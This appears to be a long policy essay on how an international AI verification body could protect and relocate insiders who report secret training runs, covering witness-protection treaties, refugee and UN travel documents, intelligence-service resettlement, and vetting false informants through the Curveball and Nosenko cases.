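
States can read "witness" more broadly, and UNODC's 2008 guide to good practice in witness protection encourages them to, by treating a person's having important information as more significant than their formal status. A government could protect the accountant under either article if it wanted to, but an unwilling government could use the narrow wording to refuse.

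It also affects the criminal law meant to deter retaliation. Article 25 of the corruption convention requires states to criminalize threats that interfere with testimony or evidence "in a proceeding". Someone who threatens the accountant before the police open a case may fall outside that offence, even though a threat is most likely to silence her then.

Article 37 of the corruption convention requires states to encourage people who took part in an offence to give investigators useful information, and it extends the protections of Article 32 to them with any necessary changes. The organized crime convention has a similar rule for members of criminal groups. An accountant who helped to hide a bribe might therefore have a better claim to relocation than a colleague who only noticed it. These rules could help AI insiders who had worked on a secret training run. But states only have to consider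 granting immunity from prosecution, so a participant could be protected from retaliation and still go to prison.

### The cybercrime convention

Article 33 of the cybercrime convention, in the text from the Council of the European Union, mostly closes this gap for the crimes it covers. States must extend protection to witnesses who "in good faith and on reasonable grounds, provide information" about an offence, or who otherwise cooperate with investigators. The clause on relocation agreements applies to the same people. Article 33 lists giving information as an alternative to testifying, but an uncooperative government could still make the strained argument that the article's heading, "Protection of witnesses", requires an informant to be a witness in some sense.

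The UN General Assembly adopted the cybercrime convention by consensus in December 2024, after five years of intensive negotiations, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia can't afford to sit out the first cybercrime treaty* (2026). This suggests that governments have little objection to promising protection for informants who never testify. They were no more willing than in 2000 to promise these informants relocation abroad, and they kept the wording that states "shall consider" relocation agreements.

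The convention is also not yet in force. It needs 40 ratifications and has three, from Qatar, Azerbaijan and Viet Nam, though 95 states have signed it, according to La Prensa's *Convención de las NN.UU contra el Ciberdelito*. The United States did not sign when the treaty opened for signature in Hanoi, and the State Department told The Record that it was still reviewing the text. *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit*, in the Dutch government's treaty database Verdragenbank, lists China as a signatory and did not list the United States at the start of September 2026. It also records Viet Nam's declaration that the convention's provisions are "non-self-executing", which generally means nobody can rely on them in court until a national law puts them into effect.

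The convention could endanger an AI insider as well as help her. Its offences include illegal access to computer systems. If Irena had copied a log file to prove her story, her government might charge her with such an offence and ask her host state to extradite her. The charge might fail because she had permission to use the system, but she would first have to fight it. The host state could refuse to extradite her if it had substantial grounds for believing that her government wanted to punish her for her political opinions. As under the Refugee Convention, though, it is unclear whether her report counts as a political opinion.

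Even a refusal carries some risk, because the host state must tell the requesting state its decision, which could suggest that the insider is there. Her government could also ask for electronic evidence about any serious crime, not only hacking. The host state may decline if the conduct is not a crime under its own law, but many countries punish the theft of trade secrets.

### What states have done with these clauses

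Members of the corruption convention have tried to strengthen Article 33, its weak article on reporting. At their conference in Atlanta in December 2023, they adopted a resolution dedicated to reporting persons. *Advancing anti-corruption through CoSP10 resolutions* (2025), a paper by the UNCAC Coalition, a network of civil society groups, calls it their first. The resolution calls on states to keep working to implement Article 33 and to extend protection, "when appropriate", to relatives. It also encourages confidential channels and, where appropriate, anonymous reports. A separate resolution on organized crime encourages states to protect reporting persons alongside witnesses in cases of corruption that involve criminal groups.

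A revised draft of the resolution, *Protection of reporting persons* (United Nations, 2023), lists Russia, the European Union, Saudi Arabia and others as sponsors. The Stepanovs' case shows that sponsoring a resolution is poor evidence of how a government treats people who report on it.

The next conference, in Doha in December 2025, adopted eleven resolutions. None was devoted to reporting persons, according to the UNCAC Coalition's *Analysis of CoSP11 Adopted Resolutions* (2026), but one addressed whistleblower reports about corruption linked to environmental crime. The resolutions are not considered legally binding, although the coalition argues that they show what governments currently agree on and that states should work towards them.

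The best available evidence on how states carry out Article 33 comes from the convention's review process, in which governments examine one another's laws. According to the Atlanta resolution, the article is among the areas that produced the most recommendations and requests for technical help. This could mean that many states protect reporting persons badly, or that many are trying to improve. A second round of reviews begins in 2027 and is supposed to cover practice as well as legislation. That should make it more informative, but states will decide whether to report publicly on their progress afterwards.

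Governments that want to write better whistleblower laws can use UNODC's guides and a toolkit described by anticor.world (2025). The toolkit sets out whom a law should protect, which channels people may use and what guarantees they should receive. This guidance mainly helps a state protect people on its own territory, and the state still needs another government's agreement to move someone abroad.

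Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania signed an agreement in 2000 on protecting witnesses and victims, under which one country can ask another to take in someone in danger. Estonia has only about 1.3 million people, so a witness may struggle to disappear there. All three countries joined the European Union in 2004, which made it much easier for their citizens to live and work in each other's countries. Governments rarely publish how many witnesses they move, so it is hard to know how much the three have used the agreement.

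The Baltic arrangement depends on mutual need, because each country may one day have a witness of its own to hide. It also depends on the home state, which must ask for help, wanting the witness to survive. All three UN conventions likewise assume that the threat comes from criminals and that the government wants to protect the witness. Irena's government would itself be the threat, so it would not ask a neighbour to take her in.

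### Would Irena qualify?

If a secret training run breaches the AI agreement but is not a crime in the insider's country, she would almost certainly not qualify for protection there under any of the three conventions. Neither the corruption convention nor the cybercrime convention covers training a model above an agreed cap. The corruption convention covers offences such as bribery, embezzlement and money-laundering, and leaves their exact description to national law. The cybercrime convention covers hacking, online fraud and similar offences.

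The organized crime convention is broader. Article 3 extends it to any "serious crime" that crosses borders and involves an organized criminal group. A serious crime is one that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years, and the group must seek money or some other material benefit. A company that trains a forbidden model for profit could conceivably be covered, but only if the law punishes that training severely enough to make it a serious crime.

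The answer could change if someone had paid an official to leave the fourth site off the declaration. Irena's report would then concern bribery, and Article 33 of the corruption convention would apply, though it is weak. But the article covers reports to "the competent authorities", and an international verification body might not count as one. Her protection would also depend on whether an official took a bribe, which has little to do with how dangerous the training run was.

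Making the violation a crime would help less than it seems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would require members to punish prohibited research, so Irena's country might well have a suitable law. But she could testify there only if prosecutors opened a case, and they answer to the government that ordered the run. A host state could open its own case if its law covered conduct abroad. It would then owe her protection as a witness, provided the other conditions were met and it needed her testimony.

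### A clause that would close the gap

An AI agreement could avoid most of these difficulties with three sentences:

> Each member shall protect anyone who, in good faith and on reasonable grounds, gives or offers the verification body information about a breach of this agreement, and any relatives this puts at risk. This duty applies whether or not the breach is a crime in any country and whether or not the person testifies. When the verification body refers such a household, each member except the one accused shall admit it and let it live and work there lawfully, up to one household a year.

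The first sentence uses the cybercrime convention's test but applies it to breaches of the agreement instead of crimes, and it names the verification body as a proper recipient. The words "or offers" let Irena ask for protection before she hands anything over. The second sentence removes the need for a prosecution. Neither sentence would give her anywhere to live, so the third replaces "shall consider" with "shall admit".

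The clause also places the duty on each member separately, whereas the asylum promise in the institute's draft falls on the members in general. The ICC has been asking its own members to accept the same number. With forty members, the clause would provide up to 39 places a year, probably more than the body would need.

Governments would object to letting an international body choose their immigrants, especially when one might be a planted informant. The clause could let a member refuse a household on security grounds if it takes another that year. This would weaken the guarantee for Irena, because several states might suspect her, but it would stop a member from refusing everyone.

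Negotiators may still reject the third sentence. They chose "shall consider" for relocation agreements in 2000, 2003 and 2024, when they were mostly thinking of witnesses against criminals, whom governments have good reason to help. An AI agreement would ask governments to take in people who had embarrassed another member, possibly a powerful one. The first two sentences would probably be easier to agree on, since the cybercrime convention already protects informants who never testify. Without the third, though, Irena would have a recognized right to protection, but no country would be obliged to admit her.

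## Whether an international organization can give residence, identity or travel documents

Even if another government agrees to take Irena's family, their own government can cancel their passports as soon as it learns her name. The four of them will need a document to travel on, a right to live in the new country, and a civil identity, meaning accepted proof of their names, births, marriage and qualifications. International organizations have tried to help refugees with all three for about a century, and the results have depended heavily on what governments had agreed to honour.

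### Nansen passports and the problem of return

After the First World War, hundreds of thousands of Russians were living abroad without papers, and the Soviet government had declared they were no longer its nationals. In 1922 Fridtjof Nansen, refugee commissioner of the League of Nations (the UN's predecessor), persuaded governments to adopt a standard certificate, soon known as the Nansen passport. The state where the refugee lived issued it, not Nansen or the League, according to the Intergovernmental Committee on Refugees' *Preparatory Documents concerning the adoption of an Identity and Travel Document* (1946). Fifty-three countries adopted the certificate, but the 1922 text did not oblige them to recognize one another's certificates, and each still decided whom to give a visa.

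The certificate also gave no right to return to the country that issued it. Germany could refuse to readmit a Russian who left Berlin for a job in Paris, and France had less reason to admit someone it might not be able to send back. The League of Nations' *Arrangement of 12 May 1926 relating to the Issue of Identity Certificates* (1926) approved return visas in principle but let governments make exceptions. Two years later, another conference recommended making the certificates valid for the return journey. The League of Nations' *Arrangement of 30 June 1928 relating to the Legal Status* (1928) records that Greece signed but reserved the right to decide case by case.

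In 1945 the Intergovernmental Committee on Refugees considered issuing a refugee travel document under its own legal authority, with national officials handing it out as the Committee's agents. Its staff thought a single issuer would make the document uniform and easy for police to recognize. States would still have granted the return visa, because only a state can promise to let someone back in. The government experts who met in London that August preferred a document that states issued in their own right, with the Committee's name on the cover.

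The 1951 Refugee Convention leaves the issuing of refugee travel documents to states. A state must give one to any refugee lawfully staying in its territory, unless compelling reasons of national security or public order prevent it. Other parties to the convention must recognize the document, and the issuing state must normally readmit the holder while it is valid. The document does not give the holder nationality or a right to enter any other country. It would be useful to Irena once she had settled in the host state, but she could not use it to get there, because she would have to be staying there lawfully to receive it.

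### Documents that organizations issue themselves

The United Nations issues its officials its own travel document, the laissez-passer. The UN's 1946 convention on privileges and immunities requires member states to accept it as valid, though they may still ask for a visa. The IAEA also uses the laissez-passer, under a 1959 agreement cited by the UN's Joint Inspection Unit (JIU 2005), so an AI verification body could probably negotiate the same arrangement.

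The United Nations (2021) does not issue the laissez-passer to consultants, outside experts, volunteers or interns, and its procedure gives administrators no discretion to make exceptions. Officials may use it only for official travel, together with a valid national passport whose details match, and must return it when they leave the organization. An insider whose government had cancelled her passport could not simply use a laissez-passer instead, even if the body hired her, and she could not use one to travel under a new name.

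The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which protects people in armed conflicts, issues emergency travel documents to people outside the organization. In March 2011, during the Libyan war, a sixteen-year-old Eritrean refugee was stranded in Benghazi without papers and at risk of sexual assault. An ICRC delegate gave her a travel document within 24 hours and drove her to the Egyptian border, according to Dubois (2012), in *ICRC travel document*. She then went to a refugee transit camp in Romania and later settled in a Western country. The ICRC issued 51,364 of these documents between 2000 and 2011, or about 4,300 a year.

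The Red Cross's emergency travel document works because every government on the route agrees to the journey beforehand. The Red Cross issues it only after the destination and transit countries have granted or promised visas, and it is valid for one journey, generally within three months. No state has a general duty to accept it. Its legal basis is also rather unclear. Dubois traces it to the Red Cross's mandate to protect prisoners and civilians and says that humanitarian law does not explicitly provide for it, while a catalogue note for the ICRC film *¿Qué es el documento de viaje de emergencia?* says the Geneva Conventions do. This legal uncertainty probably matters little to a traveller who already has her visas.

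A Red Cross travel document does not prove its holder's identity, because the Red Cross relies on what applicants say and on papers that others have issued. In 1951 a delegate in Genoa gave one to the Nazi criminal Klaus Barbie, who posed as a mechanic called Klaus Altmann and had an Italian exit visa, a Bolivian entry visa and an Allied identity card.

Irena could use such a document if her government cancelled her passport after she had reached another country. It would help her much less while she was still at home, since the Red Cross also requires the promise of an exit visa where the law requires one. The Red Cross might hesitate in either case, because it depends on governments' permission to visit prisoners and could lose that access if it became known for moving those governments' engineers abroad.

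### Kosovo, where the UN ran the registry

In 1999 the Security Council placed Kosovo under a UN administration, UNMIK. Many residents lacked Yugoslav passports or refused to carry them. In March 2000, UNMIK's *Regulation No. 2000/13 on the Central Civil Registry* (2000) set up a civil registry of habitual residents, and twelve days later UNMIK created a travel document for them. According to *Types of identification documents issued by UNMIK to ethnic Albanians in Kosovo*, habitual residents were people who were born in Kosovo, had a parent born there, or could prove five years' continuous residence.

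UNMIK, the UN mission in Kosovo, was registering the population and giving it papers. *UNMIK Travel Documents*, by the Belgrade aid group IAN, puts the number of identity cards at over a million. UNMIK could do this because it was acting as the local government, and its registrars still accepted official Yugoslav documents as proof of identity.

UNMIK could issue travel documents to Kosovo's residents but could not make other states accept them. UNMIK's *Regulation No. 2000/18 on Travel Documents* (2000) states that the document confers no nationality and does not guarantee admission to any other state. The European Union could only "encourage" its members and Kosovo's neighbours to recognize it, Agence Europe (2000) reported. At least fourteen European countries recognized it. Residents did not receive the first documents until 2001, and some queued for Yugoslav passports while they waited.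 IWPR's *Kosovo Travel Breakthrough* quotes one man who was "ashamed to wait here in front of my enemy's door". UNMIK stopped issuing the documents in 2008, and the interior ministry now issues passports under the Government of Kosovo's *Law No. 03/L-037 on Travel Documents*.

| Document | Issuer | Legal basis | Who had to recognize it | What it did not confer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nansen passport | State of residence | Intergovernmental arrangement of 1922 | Nobody, under the 1922 text | Nationality or, at first, a right to return |
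| Refugee travel document | State where the refugee lawfully stays | Refugee Convention of 1951 | All parties to the Convention | Nationality or entry to other states |
| UN laissez-passer | United Nations | Convention of 1946 | States that have joined the convention | Residence or private travel |
| Red Cross document | Red Cross | Its humanitarian mandate | Nobody, but states on the route agree first | Identity, residence or a return journey |
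| Kosovo travel document | UNMIK | Security Council resolution 1244 | Nobody outside Kosovo | Nationality or entry to other states |

### Residence and civil identity

None of these organizations could grant residence in a country it did not govern. States also control nationality. The United Nations' *A Study of Statelessness* (1949) describes each state as the only authority that can set the rules for its own nationality.

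Organizations have been able to do more to help with civil identity. The 1928 arrangement recommended that the League's representatives certify refugees' identity, family position, professional qualifications and good character. They could also confirm that a birth or marriage certificate from the old Russia had been valid under the law of the time, but governments could ignore these statements. Under the 1951 Convention, which is firmer, if a refugee cannot turn to her own country's authorities, the state where she lives must arrange for its own officials or "an international authority" to supply the papers she needs. These papers count as genuine unless someone proves otherwise.

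A verification body could do similar work. Irena's husband cannot ask his government for a copy of his teaching diploma, but the body's staff could examine what he brought with him, interview him and certify that he is a qualified teacher. A new name would still have to come from the host state.

### Hiring the insider

The body could make Irena an official. The Government of the Netherlands' *Headquarters Agreement between the International Criminal Court and the host State* (2007) exempts the ICC's staff and the relatives in their households from Dutch immigration restrictions, and lets the relatives take jobs while the official is employed there. The Court and the Dutch government can also agree, for humanitarian reasons, to count someone outside the immediate family as part of the household. A similar term might help Irena's mother if she changed her mind about moving.

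These benefits last only as long as the job. For all but senior staff, the agreement also limits immunity from prosecution to official duties, so it would probably not protect Irena if she had copied a log file before the body hired her. The UN's 1946 convention also requires the organization to tell member governments the names of its officials. If an AI agreement copied this rule, hiring Irena would mean sending her name to the ministry she had reported. If the body gave her a job with no real work, the seat state could fairly complain that it was using staff privileges to get round immigration law. A real job would be easier to defend, since an AI inspectorate needs people who understand computing clusters, but the body could not employ every insider at risk.

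The body could instead appoint her as an expert on mission, a status the UN gives to people who do a particular task for it without joining its staff. Experts have immunity from arrest during their missions, but the immunity exists for the organization's benefit. The Secretary-General must waive it if it would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm the UN's interests. Experts do not qualify for a laissez-passer, though the UN may give them a certificate that describes their mission.

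Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian, had this status in the late 1980s while writing a report on human rights for a UN body, but his government would not let him travel to Geneva to present it. The International Court of Justice advised in December 1989 that an expert's protections apply even against his own state. He still had not been able to leave when a revolution overthrew the government that month. An expert appointment might therefore give Irena a good legal argument at the airport, but it would not make the border police let her through, and it would also identify her.

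### Shelter on the premises

Dutch police on duty may not enter the ICC's buildings without its consent, except in an emergency. A verification body whose premises had similar protection could give Irena a room where foreign agents would have trouble reaching her. But the ICC must prevent people from using its premises as a refuge from arrest or justice under Dutch law. Extradition is one of the threats Irena is most likely to face. If her government asked the seat state to extradite her and a local judge ordered her arrest, the body would probably have to hand her over.

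It also leaves a person stuck. The three Congolese witnesses who sought asylum in the Netherlands spent about three years in the ICC's detention centre. A fourth Congolese witness, in a separate case reproduced by Lexploria, also tried to stop the Court from sending him back. Congo replied that he was still its prisoner and that it had transferred custody of him only temporarily. In these witnesses' cases, a Dutch court and the European Court of Human Rights disagreed about when the Netherlands became responsible for the rights of someone the ICC held on Dutch soil. Irena would not arrive as another state's prisoner, but an AI agreement should still settle in advance who is responsible for anyone inside the building.

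### A clause that binds the seat state

The ICC's agreement with the Netherlands is a more promising model. The Court gives witnesses a document stating that it needs them in The Hague and for how long. They are then exempt from Dutch immigration restrictions when they travel to testify, and the authorities may not arrest them for anything they did before they arrived. The Netherlands' *International Criminal Court Implementation Act 2002* extends the protection from arrest to experts, victims and "other persons" whose presence the Court requires. Here an international organization decides who may enter a state, because the state agreed to this beforehand.

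This arrangement is poorly suited to relocation. Witnesses' privileges end fifteen days after the Court stops needing them, provided they have had a chance to leave. The article on witnesses does not mention their families, although the article on defence lawyers mentions theirs. A verification body would need a clause granting privileges that last longer and cover the whole household.

A seat state can also break its promise. In 1988, despite its headquarters agreement with the UN, the United States refused a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, who wanted to address the General Assembly in New York. The Assembly moved the debate to Geneva. A family in danger would find it harder to go elsewhere, so the body should seek the same clause from at least one other country where it has an office.

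### What to negotiate in advance

The smallest useful set is probably four documents, two from the verification body and two from the seat state.

The body would issue an invitation certificate, which the seat state would have to honour for everyone named on it. It should use the same certificate for visiting experts and conference guests, so that an airline clerk or border guard could not tell which visitors were insiders. Any of the seat state's consulates would issue an emergency travel document with an entry visa when shown the certificate. This is better than having the body issue its own travel document, because airlines and border officials already know how to handle a state's documents. ICAO's *Machine Readable Travel Documents*, the aviation standard, treats emergency travel documents as state-issued. Visiting a consulate in her own capital would be too dangerous for Irena, so she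 would have to leave on her ordinary passport and collect the new document elsewhere.

The family would receive a temporary residence permit on arrival. It should let them work and attend school, protect them from arrest or extradition over the report, and remain valid until another state took them in. The seat state would probably want the right to run its own security checks and a limit on how many households it hosted at once.

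The body would also certify the family's identity, marriage and qualifications. As under the 1951 Convention, members would have to accept the certificate unless they could show it was wrong. It would matter most in the state that finally took the family in, which would still have to provide permanent residence, a refugee or other travel document and, if needed, a new identity.

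## Relying on a national intelligence service, and the problem of false informants

A temporary permit from the seat state would leave Irena's family waiting for a permanent home, and an intelligence service can sometimes provide one faster than any other part of a government. Some services have resettled foreign informants for decades. They have safe houses and officers who know how to check a stranger's story, and American law lets the CIA bring in a few people whom the ordinary immigration rules would keep out. A verification body that relied on such a service would gain these advantages, but the service would choose whom to help.

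### What American law offers

Section 7 of the CIA Act of 1949 gives a foreigner and their immediate family permanent residence on arrival, even if immigration law would otherwise exclude them. The Stepanovs have waited about ten years for a lesser status. According to the text in CustomsMobile's *Admission of essential aliens; limitation on number*, the CIA's director, the attorney general and the commissioner of immigration must all find that admitting the person serves national security or is essential to American intelligence work. Congress has since abolished the commissioner's office, and other agencies now do its work.

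The yearly limit of a hundred people includes relatives, according to the text of the law on FindLaw, so it would cover 25 families of four. A verification body would have to share these places with the CIA's own informants. In a memo from when Congress was considering the bill, the CIA described its interest in "a very limited number of aliens" and argued that the matter fell outside normal immigration law.

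The law does not specify who must have received the person's information. Irena could therefore qualify after speaking only to the verification body, if the three officials thought admitting her served American security. But the body would have no right to apply on her behalf, and the officials would probably want the CIA to question her first. They would have little reason to admit someone who had reported an American violation.

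An S visa would be harder for her to get. Each year 200 are available for criminal cases and 50 for terrorism cases, and unused places do not carry over, according to the Department of Justice's *S Visa Program*. In a criminal case, the informant must supply information to American law enforcement or a court, and the attorney general must consider her presence essential to an investigation or prosecution, according to Norton Tooby's *Criminal Defense of Immigrants*. Telling an international inspectorate would not meet the first requirement. The visa is also temporary, so an honest informant whose tip led nowhere could lose the right to stay. The Congressional Research Service's *Immigration* explains that a holder can become a permanent resident only if her information contributed substantially to a result, such as a successful investigation.

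### Curveball's story

Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi flew to Munich on a tourist visa in November 1999 and applied for asylum. He told immigration officials that he had embezzled money from the Iraqi government and would face prison or worse if Germany sent him home. At a refugee centre near Nuremberg he changed his story and said he had led a team that equipped trucks to brew biological weapons. This account comes from the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of ‘Curveball’*, which draws on interviews with five senior officials of the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service.

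The BND gave him two case officers and a team of scientists, who questioned him from January 2000 to September 2001. He said he had helped to assemble one mobile laboratory at Djerf al Nadaf, a group of warehouses outside Baghdad, and he named other sites. According to the Iraq Survey Group (2004), he described seven production units across Iraq and said three had begun making biological agents. He also reported that an accident in 1998 had killed twelve workers.

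American officers, who code-named him Curveball, could not question him. The BND told them that he hated Americans and spoke no English. He talked to the Germans in a mixture of Arabic, English and German, and the BND summarized the interviews in German. A Pentagon intelligence team in Munich translated the summaries into English, summarized them again and sent nearly a hundred reports to Washington.

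The fullest official account is the 2005 *Case Study* by the WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush had appointed. It found that the Pentagon's human-intelligence service did not try to check Curveball's story, because the service saw itself as a mere "conduit" and left that job to analysts. The CIA's weapons analysts believed him because his descriptions were detailed, technically plausible and consistent with what they already suspected.

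There were many warnings about Curveball. In May 2000 the BND let one American doctor take his blood to test for exposure to a biological agent. The doctor noticed that Curveball spoke excellent English and had a bad hangover. In April 2002 British intelligence told the CIA that much of his reporting was probably true but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. Satellite images showed a wall across the route he said the trucks had used, but analysts speculated that Iraq had put it up temporarily to deceive the satellites.

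According to Tyler Drumheller, the head of the CIA's European operations, a BND representative told him that autumn that Curveball had suffered a breakdown and might be a fabricator, and that the BND would deny this publicly to avoid embarrassment. The representative later said he had warned only that Curveball was a single source whose information nobody could verify (Prados, 2007, *The CURVEBALL Affair*).

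In December one of Drumheller's senior officers argued against trusting Curveball, pointing out that he had been more forthcoming when he needed help with resettlement. A weapons analyst argued for trusting him, and the analyst's view prevailed. The BND again refused access to Curveball but let the United States use his claims publicly if it protected him. Drumheller says he warned the CIA's director and deputy director before Colin Powell presented the mobile laboratories to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. Both men deny that he warned them.

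### The wall at Djerf al Nadaf

UN inspectors reached Djerf al Nadaf three days after Powell's speech and stayed for three and a half hours. They found the doors locked, according to the Los Angeles Times, so a microbiologist named Rocco Casagrande climbed through a metal flap and over a heap of corn to scrape samples from the floor and walls. He tested them that afternoon and found no trace of biological agents. Clean samples could have meant Iraq had scrubbed the building, but the layout was much harder to reconcile with Curveball's account. He had said trucks could enter at either end, but the warehouse had no garage doors there, and a solid wall six feet high surrounded most of it.

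Inspectors also searched the other sites he had named. On 7 March Hans Blix told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of mobile biological laboratories, and the invasion began less than two weeks later.

After the invasion, CIA investigators in Baghdad found that Curveball's office had fired him in 1995, the year he claimed the secret programme began. Travel records showed he was outside Iraq at the time of the supposed accident. When the BND finally let a CIA officer question him in March 2004, Curveball could not explain the wall. The CIA withdrew all his reports that May.

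In a Guardian interview republished by Common Dreams (2011), Janabi admitted that he had lied and said he had wanted to bring down Saddam Hussein. He said the BND discovered the lie in mid-2000, after questioning his former boss in a Gulf city, and that he then conceded there were no trucks. If so, the Germans had good reason to disbelieve him more than two years before Powell spoke. But Janabi is an unreliable witness, even about his own deception. He says the BND left him alone after that concession until May 2002, while BND officials say they questioned him until September 2001.

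His stated motive of toppling Saddam is also doubtful. The CIA concluded that he probably wanted permanent asylum, and he largely stopped cooperating in 2001, after Germany had granted it. Someone who wanted to topple Saddam would have had more reason to keep talking. The commission found no evidence that Iraqi exiles or any other organization had directed him, so he appears to have been a fabricator rather than a planted informant.

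His lies also harmed people he had known. Common Dreams' *Iraqi Whose Lies Made the Case for War Looks on from Afar* (2009) describes an Iraqi named Jeber who blamed the lies for his three months in CIA custody. A verification body should expect some false reports to name real engineers, whose governments or employers might punish them.

### Control of the person and control of the evidence

The BND had Curveball in its care, so it decided who could meet him, what they could ask, and how much of his answers other governments saw. This mattered in the dispute over the accident. The commission says he claimed to have been at the site when it happened, but BND officials told the Los Angeles Times that he had only heard rumours. The CIA asked for transcripts in January 2003 and did not get them, so it could not tell whether he had lied, a translator had made a mistake, or someone who relayed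 his account had embellished it.

The service also controlled his livelihood. It gave him a flat, language lessons and enough money to live without working. In 2005 it threatened to take away his salary, housing and protection if he spoke to the Los Angeles Times. It had good reason to do so, since publicity could have endangered him, but the same threat could stop an informant from correcting a false report. Janabi says the BND hinted it would keep his pregnant wife out of Germany unless he cooperated. Only he has made this claim, but any service that controls a family's visas could apply such pressure.

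Suppose an American agency resettled Irena and sent the verification body a summary of her account of the fourth site. Her government would ask to question her, and the agency would refuse. Her government could then say that the United States had paid an unknown person to accuse a rival, and the body could not show otherwise. The body would not know whether the summary left out her doubts, or whether the agency had held back similar evidence about an American ally or company. An honest agency would face the same distrust as a dishonest one, because outsiders could not tell their summaries apart.

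On the other hand, intelligence services have experience and equipment that a new inspectorate would lack. Some intelligence officers did see through Curveball. British intelligence noticed the wall, and Drumheller's staff argued that nobody had vetted him properly. The analysts and managers who discounted these doubts were mostly responsible for the failure, and an international body could make the same mistake. An intelligence service may also be the only organization that can get a family out of a country that will not let them leave.

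The inspectorates of the time had their own strengths. The IAEA recognized at once that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries. One of them gave 7 July 2000 as a Wednesday when it was a Friday. An Italian journalist had given the papers to the American embassy in Rome in October 2002, and the CIA took months to examine them. UN inspectors had also questioned Hussein Kamel after he defected. According to a press report quoted in Lowry's *The Kamel that broke Straw's back*, he told them that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological weapons, which proved largely correct.

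A verification body could therefore accept an intelligence service's help if the body's own staff could interview the insider alone, hear the original recordings and see what the service had paid her. It should also insist that her right of residence not depend on her silence. If the service refused, the body could still use the service's summary to choose where to inspect. If inspectors then found an undeclared data centre, her government would find it hard to dismiss the discovery because of where the tip came from.

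### Checking Irena's story

The WMD Commission says US vetting should have covered whether the source had the access he claimed, whether he was reliable, what his motives were, and whether a hostile service controlled him. For Irena, access is the easiest of these to check.

The body cannot call Irena's employer, but it can look for her in publications and conference programmes and discreetly ask former colleagues who now live abroad about the company's staff. It should then build a calendar of where she was and when. Curveball's story failed this test the first time anyone applied it. An access check shows only that Irena could know what she claims. A planted informant would probably pass, because her government could have given her a real job on the cluster.

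Specialists can next check any documents she brings. If she has a log of the nightly exchanges between the sites, they can compare its times and job numbers with the records the company gave inspectors. A forger may not know what those records contain, but a match would be weaker evidence if her government had prepared both the log and the records. A missing log should not count heavily against her, because copying one could send her to prison.

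The technical interview should begin with open questions, because interviewers can easily teach a source the answers. Curveball says the BND gave him a chemical engineering handbook to help him explain himself. Interviewers should ask Irena to describe an ordinary night on the cluster, including what goes wrong, then ask about the same night a week later, taking the events in a different order. They should also ask about things that someone in her job would not know. A person who answers those questions confidently is probably guessing. But a false informant's ignorance can also make him more believable. One BND analyst said it would have been easier to assume Curveball was lying if he had claimed expertise in biological weapons.

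Even excellent technical answers establish only that an informant's story is possible. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Did U.S. Assess Iraqi Bioweapon Production?* notes that American contractors built a version of the equipment Curveball described and reported that it worked. This showed that such a laboratory could be built, but did not show that Iraq had built one.

Corroboration has to come from people or records with no connection to the first source. The CIA thought three other informants supported Curveball. One later took back his story, another was an exile whom the Pentagon had already labelled a fabricator, and the third had supplied a single report. The Germans were reassured because the Americans kept telling them about these other sources. Two accounts can also match because both draw on the same public source. When an analyst said she had confirmed parts of Curveball's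 account on the internet, a CIA operations officer replied that Curveball had probably found them there too. Power use at the fourth site would support Irena's account better than a second engineer who had heard about the site from her.

The last step is a site visit. Inspectors should write down beforehand what they would expect to see if Irena were telling the truth, and what would count against her account. An empty hall proves little, because people can take computers away by lorry in a few nights. Heavy power lines and cooling equipment are much harder to remove. If the hall never had enough electricity for a large cluster, Irena is either lying or badly mistaken.

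The body also needs a way to withdraw a claim that proves false. The Pentagon issued a warning about the exile in May 2002, but it did not recall his earlier report or attach the warning to it. Analysts were using the report again by July, and Powell later used it in his speech.

### How many false insiders would get through

Suppose 200 people ask the body for relocation over several years, and its vetting accepts 90% of genuine insiders and 10% of false ones. The share of accepted people who are false then depends heavily on how many of the applicants were false. These rates are invented, and no real service publishes its own.

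| False applicants among 200 | Genuine people accepted | False people accepted | Share of accepted who are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (20%) | 144 | 4 | 3% |
| 100 (50%) | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| 160 (80%) | 36 | 16 | 31% |
| 190 (95%) | 9 | 19 | 68% |

In the third row, 16 of the 160 false applicants and 36 of the 40 genuine ones are accepted, so 16 of the 52 accepted people are false. The vetting is equally good in every row.

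It is hard to know which row is realistic. A former Pentagon intelligence official who helped question about fifty Iraqi émigrés in Germany told the Los Angeles Times that "most of it was garbage". That suggests one of the lower rows, although worthless information is not always a deliberate lie. An AI inspectorate would probably have a smaller share of false applicants, because few people can plausibly claim to have worked on a frontier training run. That share would rise, though, if word spread that a convincing story earned a family permanent residence.

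A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. Suppose a site visit also passes 90% of genuine insiders and 10% of false ones. In the third row, about 32 genuine insiders and between one and two false ones would remain, so about 5% of those remaining would be false. But the two checks together would have turned away nearly eight of the forty genuine insiders. If the second check relied on the same documents as the first, it would remove few of the remaining false insiders.

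Planted informants are more likely to pass because a state can train them and give them real records. If 30% of the false applicants in the third row passed the first check, 48 of the 84 people accepted (57%) would be false applicants.

The harm a false informant can do depends on what they can do or learn once the body accepts them. Housing a fabricator whom the body does not believe costs it some rent, but a planted informant who learns where other insiders live could get someone killed. The body should therefore decide separately whether to shelter a person and whether to act on what they say, and it should keep protected people from learning anything about one another.

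### Yuri Nosenko and the opposite mistake

Strict vetting can do serious harm to genuine informants. Yuri Nosenko, an officer of the Soviet KGB, secretly contacted the CIA in Geneva in June 1962 and defected in February 1964. *Yuriy Ivanovich Nosenko* (Combs, 1997) recounts that an earlier defector, Anatoliy Golitsyn, had predicted that the KGB would send false defectors to discredit him. Nosenko said that the KGB had not recruited Lee Harvey Oswald, who had shot President Kennedy less than three months before Nosenko defected. Moscow would have wanted Americans to believe this whether or not it was true.

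The CIA confined him for more than three years without charging him, much of it alone in a specially built cell. Interrogators found real contradictions in his story, including exaggerations about his career. But officers who believed in a Soviet plot dismissed the evidence in his favour, reasoning that if his information was valuable, the KGB must have given it up to support an even larger deception. The analysts who explained away the wall at Djerf al Nadaf reasoned in much the same way, but to defend their source.

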